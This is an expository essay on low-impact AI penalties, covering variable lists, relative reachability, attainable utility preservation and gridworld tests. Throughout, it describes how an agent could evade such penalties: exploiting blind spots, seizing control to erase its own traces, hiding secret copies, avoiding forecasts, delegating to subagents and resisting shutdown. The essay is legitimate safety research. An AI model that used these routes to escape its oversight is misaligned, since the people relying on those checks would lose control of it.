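If variables move in groups, a million of them may catch no more plans than 10,000 independent ones would. If some plans disturb little, those plans determine how long the list has to be. The designers would need about 184,000 variables to get down to one escape, nine times as many as before, even though the average plan is just as disturbing. A long enough list solves both of these problems but not the last one, where the same thousand plans that escape a million variables also escape a billion, unless the new variables reflect something that the old ones missed.

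The variables are likely to share blind spots because the people who list them will tend to choose things that somebody already measures, such as prices, traffic and weather. These may reflect industrial activity very well but hardly reflect the reading of private messages. The search for a high score also favours plans whose effects fall in a blind spot, because the penalty lowers the score of every plan that disturbs the tracked variables. One such plan is enough to cause a large hidden effect, just as one wrong rating was enough to make the trains crash in the example from Cross and colleagues.

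Dependence can also help the designers. If every route to great power requires a large amount of computing, tracking all the large data centres would expose plans that a million thermometers would miss. Tracking a few such bottlenecks would be more useful than tracking a very long miscellaneous list of variables. But the designers would need to know what dangerous plans have in common, and the original proposal was attractive because it didn't require this knowledge.

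In the comments, Armstrong said that good variables would be numerous, would be hard to predict when the AI changes little and easier to predict when it changes a lot, and would probably reveal misbehaviour. Armstrong mainly worried that designers might not find enough of them to cover every way an AI could misbehave.

About a year later, in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong judged another idea from the 2012 post the most promising. It penalises an AI if the fact that someone switched it on is too informative about the future, compared with all the other available evidence. That wouldn't require a list of variables, but it would require a way to measure how important a piece of evidence is, which the 2012 post didn't have.

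One commenter objected to reasoning from the absence of an obvious loophole, and quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a design can be so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. Armstrong answered that a design without an obvious flaw is still more likely to work than one with an obvious flaw, and suggested testing the idea on toy problems.

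The commenter also proposed a contest in which a group of people builds a network of constraints and someone considerably more intelligent than its members looks for a way around it. The commenter guessed that each attempt would have about a 1% chance of success and take a few days, so that the constraints would fail within a year. At three days per attempt, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 71%. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a defence that nearly always holds can still fail against an opponent that keeps trying. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly point out that people patching a design stop when they can't think of further problems, which may be well before the design is safe.

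### When more variables make the penalty smaller

A further problem is that adding variables to the simplest version of Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty can reduce R. In this version, R is the largest gap between any single cell's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. If the list includes many unpredictable variables, every cell is very improbable in both cases, so the gap is tiny.

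In the workshop example, with the vase and the river tracked, dumping the solvent gave an R of 0.94 and a penalty of 94 points. Suppose the designers add a variable that the agent can neither predict nor influence, such as whether a certain share price will rise or fall tomorrow, each with probability 0.5. Every cell splits in half, so the largest gap falls to 0.47 and the penalty to 47 points. Ten independent variables of this kind reduce the penalty to about 0.09 points. Dumping saves the agent time worth 20 points, which now exceeds the penalty, so the agent pollutes the river even though the river is tracked.

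The designers can avoid this by adding up the gaps and taking half of the total:

R = ½ × Σ over cells c of | P(c | on) − P(c | off) |

In the workshop, the four gaps were 0.94, 0.55, 0.01 and 0.38, so half their sum is again 0.94. It stays at 0.94 when the ten share prices are added to the list, because the gaps for the parts of each split cell add up to the cell's original gap. No additional variable can lower this version of R. Armstrong had already summed the gaps over all the groups of worlds in a 2012 post, and Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their maximum could work.

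A sum can fail in the opposite direction, since many trivial gaps can add up until the penalty saturates. Victoria Krakovna's first concern in her answer to the question *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* is that things people don't care about, such as the positions of air molecules, will dominate impact measures in the real world.

### Is evasion worth the risk?

The ceiling on the task score may make up for some gaps in the list. Armstrong argued in the comments that if the goal is easy to achieve, the AI can gain only a little more by taking over everything, so even a small penalty should deter it.

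Suppose the agent can earn at most 1,000 points for paperclips, μ is 10,000, and an ordinary factory plan earns 999 points. Taking over the world would secure the last point. If the factory plan has no impact at all, the takeover is worthwhile only if its R is below 0.0001. With the summed version of R, this means roughly that the agent must be 99.99% sure that the tracked variables will look no different from the baseline. Suppose also that a takeover would disturb a million variables unless the agent actively held each one in place, and that slips were independent. The chance of a slip would then have to be below one in ten billion for each variable.

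This is the strongest part of the case, and it explains why an imperfect list might still work. Even a small chance that a plan will disturb something is enough to deter the agent, because the expected penalty is larger than the plan's possible gain.

However, the calculation assumes that the ordinary plan incurs no penalty. If running the factory has an R of 0.01 because it affects the price of steel, the penalty is 100 points and the score falls to 899. A takeover that held the steel price and nearly everything else in place might have an R of 0.005, for a score of 950. The takeover now scores 51 points higher, almost entirely because its penalty is lower.

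The ceiling limits what an agent can gain on the task, but it doesn't similarly limit what the agent can gain by removing the traces of its ordinary work. A penalty on the whole world can therefore give the agent a reason to seek control over the world. The replies don't answer this part of Yudkowsky's objection.

A plan that affects only untracked variables carries no such risk. The agent does not need to hold any tracked variable in place, so, as with the cauldron, a tiny gain is enough to make the plan attractive. The ceiling therefore gives people little protection against plans that the agent knows will disturb nothing on the list, though it protects them well against plans that might disturb something on it.

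### What the list has to leave out

Even if designers could track everything, the method would require them to leave out variables that differ just because the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption. Armstrong and Levinstein would still track the consumption of a whole county, where normal variation hides the AI's share. That variation could also hide some other uses of power by the AI. Suppose a county's consumption varies from day to day in a bell-shaped pattern with a standard deviation of 50 megawatts. One extra megawatt changes the summed R by about 0.008, which adds 0.8 points to the penalty if μ is 100. The designers want the penalty to be small for the megawatt that runs the AI, but it would be about as small for another megawatt used to run secret copies of the AI elsewhere in the county.

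People's knowledge of the AI is harder to leave out. If they learn that it did something, the news alone might affect economic policy or the future development of AI, and in turn a large share of the tracked variables. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box so that nobody outside can see whether it is on. The penalty is meant to restrain the AI, while the box removes the differences that would arise from its mere existence, so that the remaining ones come from its decisions.

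An AI that answers questions can't stay invisible in this way. A commenter on the 2012 post imagined asking one whether a certain program halts, where the answer proves a theorem that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. The AI foresees this, and also that refusing to answer would reveal something, so it has no reply that leaves the world unchanged. Yudkowsky suggested a similar example from personal life, in which the answer causes a researcher to leave a partner and the AI goes to great lengths to reunite them.

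With the unsafe output channel, people's reactions to the message no longer count, so the AI loses its reason to reunite the couple. But harm done through the message doesn't count either, and the danger grows with what a message can contain. A long technical design might do almost anything, far more than a yes-or-no answer could. The commenter on *reduced impact ai no back channels* warns that if the range of possible outputs is too large, the AI can pursue its goal through the output itself, and that for some problems no range may be both safe and sufficient.

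Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a narrower exemption. Suppose that people want stock market advice. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random device picks one instead. If the chosen stock turns out to beat all the others, people announce that the advice was good. The random device succeeds once in a thousand times. The penalty then compares only worlds in which the announcement took place:

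R = max over cells c of | P(c | on, A) − P(c | off, A) |

Here A is the announcement. The AI might raise the probability of A from 0.001 to 0.3 without penalty, because the comparison starts from the assumption that A happened. Everything else has to look as it would have after a lucky guess. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump", which makes a good outcome more likely when people might have reached it anyway.

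This closes part of the gap left by the unsafe output channel. If the AI's message also persuaded a factory owner to dump solvent in a tracked river, the pollution would now raise R, because a lucky random pick would not have caused it. An untracked river would be no better protected than before. The exemption also helps only with goals that people have some chance of achieving without the AI. If that chance is too small, the comparison is with a very unusual world, and closely resembling that world does not guarantee safety.

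Some tasks need an effect so large that no lucky guess could produce it. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A low-impact AI wouldn't help aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large effect. They propose using two AIs, Alice and Bob, each of which considers only the possibility that the other is off. Alice supplies the correct horizontal coordinate. In the world Alice considers, Bob supplies nothing, the laser misses, and Alice's impact is low. Bob supplies the vertical coordinate for the same reason, and the laser hits.

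Alice and Bob must not find out about each other. If they were robots that could see each other at work, each would have to act on an assumption that it could see was false, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. The arrangement is meant to exempt one large effect, deflecting the asteroid, and still penalise everything that either AI might do alone. But it also exempts any other effect that occurs only when both AIs are on. The commenter on the later post worries about this kind of harm, in which several AIs each answer part of a question and their answers fit together like one large and dangerous message.

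## What a finer state description costs

Any list of tracked variables can miss some effects. Tracking everything, down to the position of every particle, would leave no effect hidden, but the penalty would also count a vast number of changes that nobody cares about. These can make up so much of the total that the changes that matter barely affect it.

### When every action has the same penalty

Arbital rejects defining low impact as affecting as few variables as possible, because every event slightly affects every later one. A twitching thumb sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually exert tiny forces on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If each affected atom counts as one unit of impact, the measure assigns the same impact to a thumb twitch and a war.

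Measuring how far each variable moves would distinguish the twitch from the war, but only for a while, because chaotic systems amplify small differences. Suppose that any disturbance to the atmosphere doubles every two days until it is as large as the ordinary variation in the weather. A breath that starts at a trillionth of that size reaches it after 40 doublings, or 80 days. A factory that disturbs the air a billion times as much reaches it after 20 days. In both cases, the weather a year later is completely different from what it would have been. Naiff and Goel describe a similar chain of effects on human lives. Someone lifts a finger, the weather changes, a conception happens a few seconds later than it would have, and a child with different genes is born.

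If the baseline is a world where the AI was never on, a world with even an idle AI differs from it in microscopic detail. A saturated penalty then takes the same amount off every plan's score, so the AI behaves as if there were no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein find an extreme version of this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is infinite because the AI is certainly on in one distribution and certainly off in the other.

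If the baseline is doing nothing, an idle agent gets no penalty and every other plan gets nearly the maximum. Suppose finishing the workshop job is worth 60 points and dumping the solvent in the river saves time worth another 20. Suppose also that tracking every particle raises R from 0.38 to 0.97 for proper disposal and from 0.94 to 0.99 for dumping.

| Tracked variables | R, proper disposal | R, river | Agent dumps | Agent disposes properly | Agent does nothing |
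|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase and river | 0.38 | 0.94 | μ below 36 | μ from 36 to 158 | μ above 158 |
| Every particle | 0.97 | 0.99 | μ below 81 | Never | μ above 81 |

Lindner and colleagues call this an inaction incentive. Either the agent does nothing, or μ is so low that the penalty hardly restrains it. A designer whose agent does nothing will probably lower μ, and this agent pollutes the river as soon as it starts working, so inaction is less safe than it looks.

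Once an agent acts in a chaotic system, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid steering the chaos. As Arbital points out, any action would eventually leave all the air molecules in different places, so the penalty is already at its maximum and doesn't increase if the agent directs a hurricane at a particular region.

The natural remedy is a coarser description. Lindner and colleagues compare it to forecasting demand for an online shop, where broad totals are more useful than a separate model of each potential customer. But a coarser description doesn't make the atmosphere any less sensitive, and the difference can still show up in a coarse variable such as whether it rains in a certain city.

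### Holding the world still

Some penalties reward an agent for stopping the world from varying. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done without it. The AI might also spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state.

One measure that creates this incentive adds up each atom's expected distance from its average position in the do-nothing world. The same arithmetic applies to larger things. Suppose the temperature in a town next month follows a bell curve with a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. The agent's ordinary work changes the weather unpredictably but leaves this distribution unchanged. The agent could also build a machine that holds the temperature at exactly 15 °C.

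| Measure | Doing nothing | Ordinary work | Temperature held at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the baseline mean | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Average distance between the two worlds | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Summed gaps in probability, cells one degree wide | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

Under the first measure, even doing nothing incurs a penalty, and the agent can remove it only by controlling the weather. The second row is the type of distance that Naiff and Goel use, assuming that the weather in the two worlds is independent. It still rewards the machine, but less. Only the comparison of probabilities penalises the machine, because a constant temperature differs greatly from the pattern people would have had without the agent.

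An agent that plans over many tasks has a further reason to freeze things. In an example from Arbital, an AI paints cars with nanomachines that also quietly set up a weather-control system. The system doesn't undo the first job's disturbance to the weather, but it prevents later jobs from disturbing it. If each of 1,000 later jobs would otherwise add 1 point to the AI's penalty, and building the system adds 50, the total penalty falls by 950 points.

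### Counting only predictable effects

The main reply is to penalise only the effects an agent can predict, as Armstrong and Levinstein do in the case of the breakfast that swings an election.

Paul Christiano has used a simple model to defend this reply. Suppose a hurricane forms exactly when an odd number of 1,001 small events occur, and the agent controls one of them. Its action always decides whether there is a hurricane, but the agent has to know all the other events to know which way. If it is wrong about each of them independently with probability p, its action changes the probability of a hurricane by (1 − 2p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

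| Accuracy on each of the other events | Change in the probability of a hurricane |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.000000002 |
| 99.9% | 0.14 |
| 99.99% | 0.82 |

If even one of the events is a fair coin toss, the change is exactly zero, however well the agent knows the rest. Real weather probably depends on many such events, so the reply is strong for hurricanes. It is weaker for short chains of events, such as who will read an email and how they will respond, because a capable agent may be able to predict every step.

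The table also illustrates a warning from Lindner and colleagues. The better an agent predicts the details of what it does, for example with a powerful physics engine, the stronger its incentive to do nothing. They don't recommend limiting an agent's foresight, because it needs foresight to avoid side effects.

The reply can give an agent a reason to stay ignorant, if the penalty depends on what the agent knows when it acts. Suppose that switching on a machine will move a storm from one town to another. Without a forecast, the agent thinks each town is equally likely to be hit whether the machine is on or off, so R is 0. If the agent knew from a perfect forecast which town would be hit in each case, R would be 1. An agent that wants a low penalty therefore has a reason not to look at the forecast, even though looking might save a town.

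The total number of sick people also varies for reasons unrelated to the poison, so tracking it is a weaker answer than it seemed to Arbital's objection about poison whose victims are unknown. Suppose the number of people who fall ill each month has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1,500. A release that causes 1,000 extra cases then has a summed R of about 0.26, and one that causes 100 has an R below 0.03. With μ at 100, an agent that knowingly makes 100 people ill loses fewer than 3 points.

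The designers could compare the expected number of cases instead of the probabilities. That number rises by 100, however much the total normally varies. But then they have to decide how many points a case of illness is worth compared with a change in rainfall or the price of steel.

### Weighting a million variables

Suppose the state description has a million variables, and a disaster shifts 100 of them by 1 each. An impact measure that averages the shifts over all the variables gives the disaster a score of 0.0001. A trivial disturbance that shifts 10,000 variables by 0.05 each gets 0.0005, five times as much. Adding more variables that the disaster doesn't affect lowers its score further.

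Taking the largest shift instead of the average solves this, since the disaster now scores 1 and the trivial disturbance 0.05. But any plan that shifts a single unimportant variable by 1 also scores 1. Worse, once the agent's ordinary work has shifted that variable by 1, the agent can also cause the disaster without raising the penalty. A compromise is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared shift, which gives large shifts more weight than the average does.

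| Change | Average | Root mean square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster, 100 variables by 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Trivial, 10,000 variables by 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Trivial, 1 variable by 1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Trivial, 100,000 variables by 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.05 |

The root mean square ranks the disaster above the first two trivial changes but below the last. No formula of this kind can always get the order right, because it uses only how many variables change and by how much. A hundred variables that record deaths and a hundred that record the pesticide on strawberries get the same penalty if they change by the same amounts.

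A formula without explicit weights still has implicit ones, because somebody has to choose the units. Recording a factory's waste in kilograms instead of tonnes makes it count a thousand times as much. Dividing each shift by the variable's normal variation isn't neutral either, because it gives more weight to variables that normally vary less. If the agent can predict the moon's distance to within a centimetre and a city's weekly deaths to within 30, moving the moon by a metre counts 100 times as much as killing 30 people.

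Dividing by normal variation is also risky, because a variable that almost never changes has a normal variation close to zero. Arbital describes a proposed penalty, X/Y, that Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to because Y could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a 10¹⁵-point penalty lowers the expected score by 1,000 points, which may be more than the whole task is worth. A penalty therefore mustn't grow faster than the probability of incurring it falls.

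Taking the weights from physics also works badly. Naiff and Goel object to it using Armstrong's example of an AI that slightly disturbs the planets' orbits, and rough numbers strengthen their objection. Humanity weighs very roughly 5 × 10¹¹ kg and the Earth 6 × 10²⁴ kg. If impact is mass times distance moved, shifting the Earth by one metre counts about a million times as much as carrying every person on it 10,000 kilometres. If killing everyone helped the AI to correct the orbits, a penalty based on displaced mass would favour doing so.

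### Can weights avoid human values?

Arbital leaves open the possibility that developers could train an AI to make low-impact plans even if nobody finds a compact rule for low impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein offer a measure that needs no weights. They start from the idea that a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace probably had very little impact. They imagine a reasoner with unlimited computing power that receives a random sample of all the facts about the world fifty years from now. The measure is the fraction of the facts this reasoner needs before the evidence favours either "the AI was on" or "the AI was off" over the other by more than ten to one. A smaller fraction means a larger impact. This also avoids saturation, because an AI detectable only from the complete set of facts counts as having less impact than one that left traces everywhere.

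The number of traces an event leaves, meaning facts that reveal it, is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose poisoning a village well leaves 10 traces and harmlessly tinting the world's paint leaves 10,000. To have an even chance of including at least one trace, the sample must contain 6.7% of all facts for the well but only 0.007% for the paint. The measure therefore assigns the paint a much larger impact.

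Naiff and Goel argue the opposite, that measuring impact requires specifying what is relevant to humans. In their view, the orbit example seems wrong only because people care more about human lives than about orbits. Their answer is more convincing because each of the value-free rules above can rank something trivial above a disaster. That doesn't mean designers need a complete theory of human values, since they can know that a hurricane matters more than a rearrangement of the clouds without one.

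Naiff and Goel also give reasons why impact may be easier to learn than values as a whole. The measure has to be accurate mainly for low-impact plans, because those are the ones the agent should choose. For other plans, it only has to be good enough to steer the agent away. Designers can also tolerate overestimating an impact, since this only makes the agent less useful. But if they overestimate every impact out of caution, the penalty saturates again.

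### Lists that go out of date

Even a good list with good weights suits only an agent with particular abilities. Tracking the vase and the river may be enough for a workshop robot that can only mop and carry things. If its owner connects it to the internet, it can also read customers' messages and place orders, and the list covers neither. Arbital describes a list of dangerous variables as a blacklist, which leaves an AI that gains new abilities free to affect anything not on it.

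An agent may also change the variables it uses. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced AI might benefit from replacing its description of the world with one that predicts better, and the designers would then have no control over how fine the new description is. A finer description could saturate the penalty, and a coarser one could leave out effects that the old one included. The designers could keep a fixed list of variables for the penalty and let the agent plan with whatever variables it likes. But the agent would still have to work out what the designers' variables correspond to in its new description.

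A penalty on fine-grained variables can fail if the agent's model of the world changes. In Arbital's account, if the penalty adds up the movements of atoms and the AI comes to believe that there are only quarks, the measure might return zero for everything. The opposite can also happen. During training, an AI may have a simple model in which each action affects only a few things, and the penalty works as intended. If it later adopts a more accurate model in which every action affects everything, the penalty saturates. The AI would then become unsafe only after passing every test, possibly when it is already too intelligent for anyone to shut it down.

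Naiff and Goel discuss these changes under Armstrong's term "model splintering", where a concept that was clear in one model is no longer clear in a better one. This happens to people too. Someone who loses their faith, for example, stops seeing private blasphemy as a very serious act and comes to see it as having hardly any impact.

In the workshop, suppose the agent's first model has a single variable for how dirty the river is, and its next model has separate variables for cloudiness and solvent concentration. The old variable could correspond to either new one, because every polluted river the agent has encountered was also cloudy. If the agent takes "dirty" to mean "cloudy", a colourless solvent adds nothing to the penalty, although the designers believe they are tracking pollution.

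Some variables keep their meaning better than others when our description of the world changes. Physicists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and a penalty on the amount of caloric in a room would have lost its meaning when they gave up that idea. A penalty on temperature would have survived, because temperature can still be calculated from the motion of molecules. It is hard to know in advance which of today's variables will keep their meaning as temperature did.

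Naiff and Goel suggest teaching an AI about impact last, once it has a model of the world, and without changing that model. One option they mention is training a separate classifier to recognise high-impact outcomes. However, the AI's later discoveries could still disrupt what it has learned about impact.

### Is there a level of detail that avoids both failures?

For a given agent and task, there may be. The list has to be fine enough to give harmful plans a clearly higher R than acceptable ones, and coarse enough to keep R low for the acceptable plans. Suppose the best acceptable plan earns u points on the task and has an impact of R, while a harmful plan earns g points more and has a higher impact, R′. A value of μ makes the agent choose the acceptable plan over both the harmful plan and doing nothing if

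g / (R′ − R) < μ < u / R

If the measure tracks the vase and the river, values of μ between 36 and 158 work. If it tracks every particle, μ would have to be both above 1,000 and below 62, so no value works. If it tracks only the vase, R′ equals R, and again no value works.

The range is easiest to find where small changes stay small. When an office agent can edit only emails, calendars and tickets, changing one entry leaves the others as they were unless a program links them, so designers can track every entry without saturating the penalty. But these records don't include what people do after reading the emails, and a list that covered their reactions would again include things that are hard to predict and weigh.

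For agents that act in the physical world, Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, which are useful for many tasks, from atypical ones. A detailed list of variables will paralyse the agent if its surroundings are highly sensitive to a typical action such as moving around. The same detail does little harm if they are highly sensitive only to an atypical action such as firing an onboard weapon, because the agent rarely needs to do that. A robot with a narrow job in a stable building may therefore get by with a fixed list, provided its designers know which harms to look for and its abilities don't change.

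A highly capable agent with an open-ended task is the hardest case. It can predict more of its own small effects, which pushes the penalty towards saturation, and it can affect more things that the description leaves out. Designers would have to make the description coarser to counter the first problem and add variables to counter the second. They might manage both for a while by dropping trivial variables and adding important ones, but they would have to know which variables are important and keep revising the description as the agent learns.

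## Penalising changed options instead of changed variables

Designers could also compare what the agent is still able to do, instead of comparing the values of variables. In a factory, spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders making any product that requires it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, argue that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it. If so, a penalty on changed options might cover harms that nobody thought to list.

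### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues start from how easily an agent can get from one state of the world to another. They define the reachability of state x from state s as

reach(s, x) = max over plans of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the plan takes to arrive at x, and γ is 1 or slightly less. The agent's present state has a reachability of 1, more distant states have less, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. If γ is exactly 1, only the probability of ever arriving matters.

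An obvious penalty would be the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state s′, which is 1 − reach(s, s′). But this takes its maximum value after any irreversible act, so an agent that has to break one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over a whole set of states S:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × sum over states x in S of max( reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )

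Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, which gives eight states. With γ = 1, an agent that has broken nothing can reach all eight. After breaking one vase it can reach four, for a penalty of 0.5, and after breaking all three it can reach only one, for a penalty of 0.875. The penalty rises because the agent can't mend the vases, so nobody has to tell it that broken vases are bad.

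### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the states with auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't pursuing but could. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on that goal if it took action a in state s and then devoted itself entirely to the goal. The penalty compares this with doing nothing for one step, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = sum over goals i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

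Dividing the result by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) keeps the penalty the same when every goal is scored in larger units. The penalty is then multiplied by μ and subtracted from the task reward.

Suppose the workshop agent could score 10, 10 and 5 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing. If it used stolen passwords to take over a second robot, it could score 15, 15 and 8. The changes add up to 13, or 0.52 after dividing by 25. At μ = 100, the penalty for taking over the robot is 52 points, even though no list of variables includes passwords or robots.

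The absolute value signs mean that the penalty covers gains in what the agent could achieve as well as losses. Turner and colleagues want this because people may need to switch the agent off. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so hiding in the factory to avoid shutdown raises what it could achieve on every goal. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also interfere with desirable changes.

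If attainable utility preservation uses one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, it becomes a version of relative reachability that penalises gains in reachability as well as losses.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that options matter because people will probably want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to complete a future task, drawn at random from all possible goal states. On its own, this reward would encourage the agent to take food away from someone who is eating, because future tasks might involve the food.

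To prevent that, the method compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far, and gives credit for a future task only when both agents have completed it. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the credit in a predictable world is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. With γ = 0.9 and a reference agent that needs two steps, an agent that needs five steps gets 0.59, while one that needs either one or two gets 0.81. In predictable worlds, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

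### Which untracked changes register

Turner has adopted the requirement that any measure meant for an advanced agent must cover so many kinds of change that no clever strategy can produce one that escapes it. A list of variables fails this test if it omits anything important. Measures that track options do better in some cases, because a single untracked variable can affect much of what an agent is able to do.

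Suppose the workshop's state description records only whether the floor is clean and whether the vase is intact, but the agent's own model of the world includes much more. If the agent tips solvent into the tank that supplies its mop bucket, it can no longer clean the floor. It therefore can't reach half of the four states, and relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 even though the state description leaves out the tank. If the agent instead pours the solvent into the town's wells, which it never uses, it can still reach all four states as easily as before.

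| Untracked change | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent in the agent's water tank | Penalty | Penalty |
| Control of a second robot | No penalty, as options only grow | Penalty |
| Solvent in wells the agent never uses | No penalty | No penalty |

(The right-hand column assumes auxiliary goals that concern only the floor and the vase.)

The polluted wells are a hidden effect under both measures because both use the agent's options as a stand-in for people's. Turner's original proposal explicitly relied on this approximation, which is reasonable for things that the agent and people both need, such as energy or factory equipment, but much weaker for things that only people need, such as drinking water or privacy. *Be Considerate* (2021) identifies the same dependence on the agent's options in the future-task approach, where the extra reward comes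 from the agent's own ability to do later tasks.

Turner also proved that if the auxiliary goals include every computable goal, no action can change how well the agent could do on its main goal without changing how well it could do on some other goal. So an agent can't advance its task without some penalty. But this applies to taking the solvent to the depot as much as to pouring it into the wells, and it doesn't guarantee that pouring it into the wells will get the larger penalty.

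Tracking the wells would help, but less if the agent is powerful. Naiff and Goel argue that a powerful enough agent can cause large effects and still keep its options, because it has so many actions available. Suppose the description has a single variable for the wells, clean or polluted, and γ is 0.99. If the agent can't clean the wells again, polluting them gives a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. If it could clean them within ten steps, the penalty is about 0.05, and with γ = 1 it is zero. The penalty is this low even if the agent never cleans the wells, and it doesn't account for the people who drink the polluted water.

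### How the state description returns

Choosing the set of states S in relative reachability raises the same problem as choosing variables. If S distinguishes only an intact vase from a broken one, polluting the river adds no penalty. If S also distinguishes a clean river from a polluted one, and the agent can't clean the river, polluting it makes half the states unreachable. In principle S could contain every state of the world, but the exact measure needs the reachability of every state from every other. Krakovna and colleagues say that this isn't feasible beyond very simple environments, and suggest using a set of representative states. Someone then has to decide which differences those states should reflect.

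Attainable utility preservation still depends on which variables the auxiliary goals take as input. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using those three tasks as auxiliary goals when it gets a more ambitious job. The agent would then be careful with vases, floors, equipment and anything else relevant to those goals. This would protect far more than a list of three variables would, including things like the water tank, but the town's wells aren't relevant to any of the three goals. Lindner and colleagues note that both this measure and the future-task approach still need someone to specify which future tasks the agent might want to do.

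Even with random goals, the designer must choose which variables the goals depend on. If they depend only on the agent's observations, a harm that never affects those observations adds nothing to the penalty.

This choice matters a great deal in the chemical plant example, where a penalty on the mass of waste made the controller prefer the toxic reaction. Reaction A releases 10 kg of harmless waste, reaction B releases 2 kg of toxic waste, and both are equally productive. Suppose first that the states or goals concern only the plant's own equipment. Neither reaction affects what the controller can do with the equipment afterwards, so the penalty is zero for both. This improves on the mass penalty because the controller no longer prefers B, but it still has no reason to avoid B.

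Now suppose S records how many kilograms of each kind of waste the plant has released, from 0 to 20, which gives 441 states. The plant can release more of either kind but can't take any back. After reaction A, 231 states are still reachable, and after reaction B, 399 are. Relative reachability therefore penalises A, the harmless reaction, about five times as heavily as B, the toxic one.

| Input to the measure | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Choice |
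|---|---|---|---|
| States or goals about the equipment | 0 | 0 | Either |
| States recording kilograms of each waste | 0.48 | 0.10 | B |
| One auxiliary goal, fish living in the river | 0 | 0.80 | A |

The last row uses attainable utility preservation with a goal for which the controller could score 1 after staying idle or running A, but only 0.2 after running B. It gets the right answer because somebody who knew that toxic waste kills fish chose the goal. Lindner and colleagues argue more generally that designers can use the auxiliary goals to express how much they mind each side effect, but can misspecify those goals like any other reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback, which would bring human values into relative reachability too.

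### Subagents

These measures track what one agent can do, so that agent may be able to avoid the penalty by having another machine act for it. Armstrong sets out this objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

Suppose the workshop agent builds a robot that will finish the job and gather resources. If the robot takes orders from the agent, the agent's attainable scores rise from 10, 10 and 5 to 15, 15 and 8, and the penalty for building it is 52 points. If the robot pursues the task but takes no orders, the agent's own scores can stay the same, in which case the penalty is zero. The agent can then do nothing while the robot works. A stepwise baseline compares each of the agent's actions with doing nothing, so the agent receives no penalty during this time either.

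According to Naiff and Goel, subagents can get around a limit on gains in the agent's ability but not a limit on losses. The objection therefore applies directly to attainable utility preservation, which relies on penalising gains to stop an agent from acquiring power. It doesn't directly defeat relative reachability, but that measure lets the agent gain power and use it to keep its options open while causing large effects. Naiff and Goel add that the subagent must not be under the agent's control when it starts to act, since its actions would otherwise count as the agent's own. An agent could also persuade a person to do the work instead of building a machine.

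By contrast, a penalty on tracked variables also covers the robot's changes to those variables. With a stepwise baseline, it covers them only if the penalty for building the robot includes effects far enough in the future, because the robot's later actions add nothing to the penalty while the agent stands still.

### Tests in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these measures in gridworlds, tiny environments made of squares, like a board game. Besides the sushi and vase conveyor belts, Krakovna and colleagues used a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent still can.

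Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Scores are averages over 20 random seeds, with 0 for the unsafe route and 1 for the safe one. Agents with no penalty scored 0. Agents penalised for the difficulty of returning to the baseline also scored 0, because even the safe push leaves the agent on the other side of the box and so can't be undone exactly. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1 with every baseline.

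Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds and 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state. The agents did not observe the points they lost for side effects.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
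| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The right-hand column covers agents that planned ahead with a perfect model of their world. A version that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test, because it compared only one step at a time and missed most of the delayed effect.

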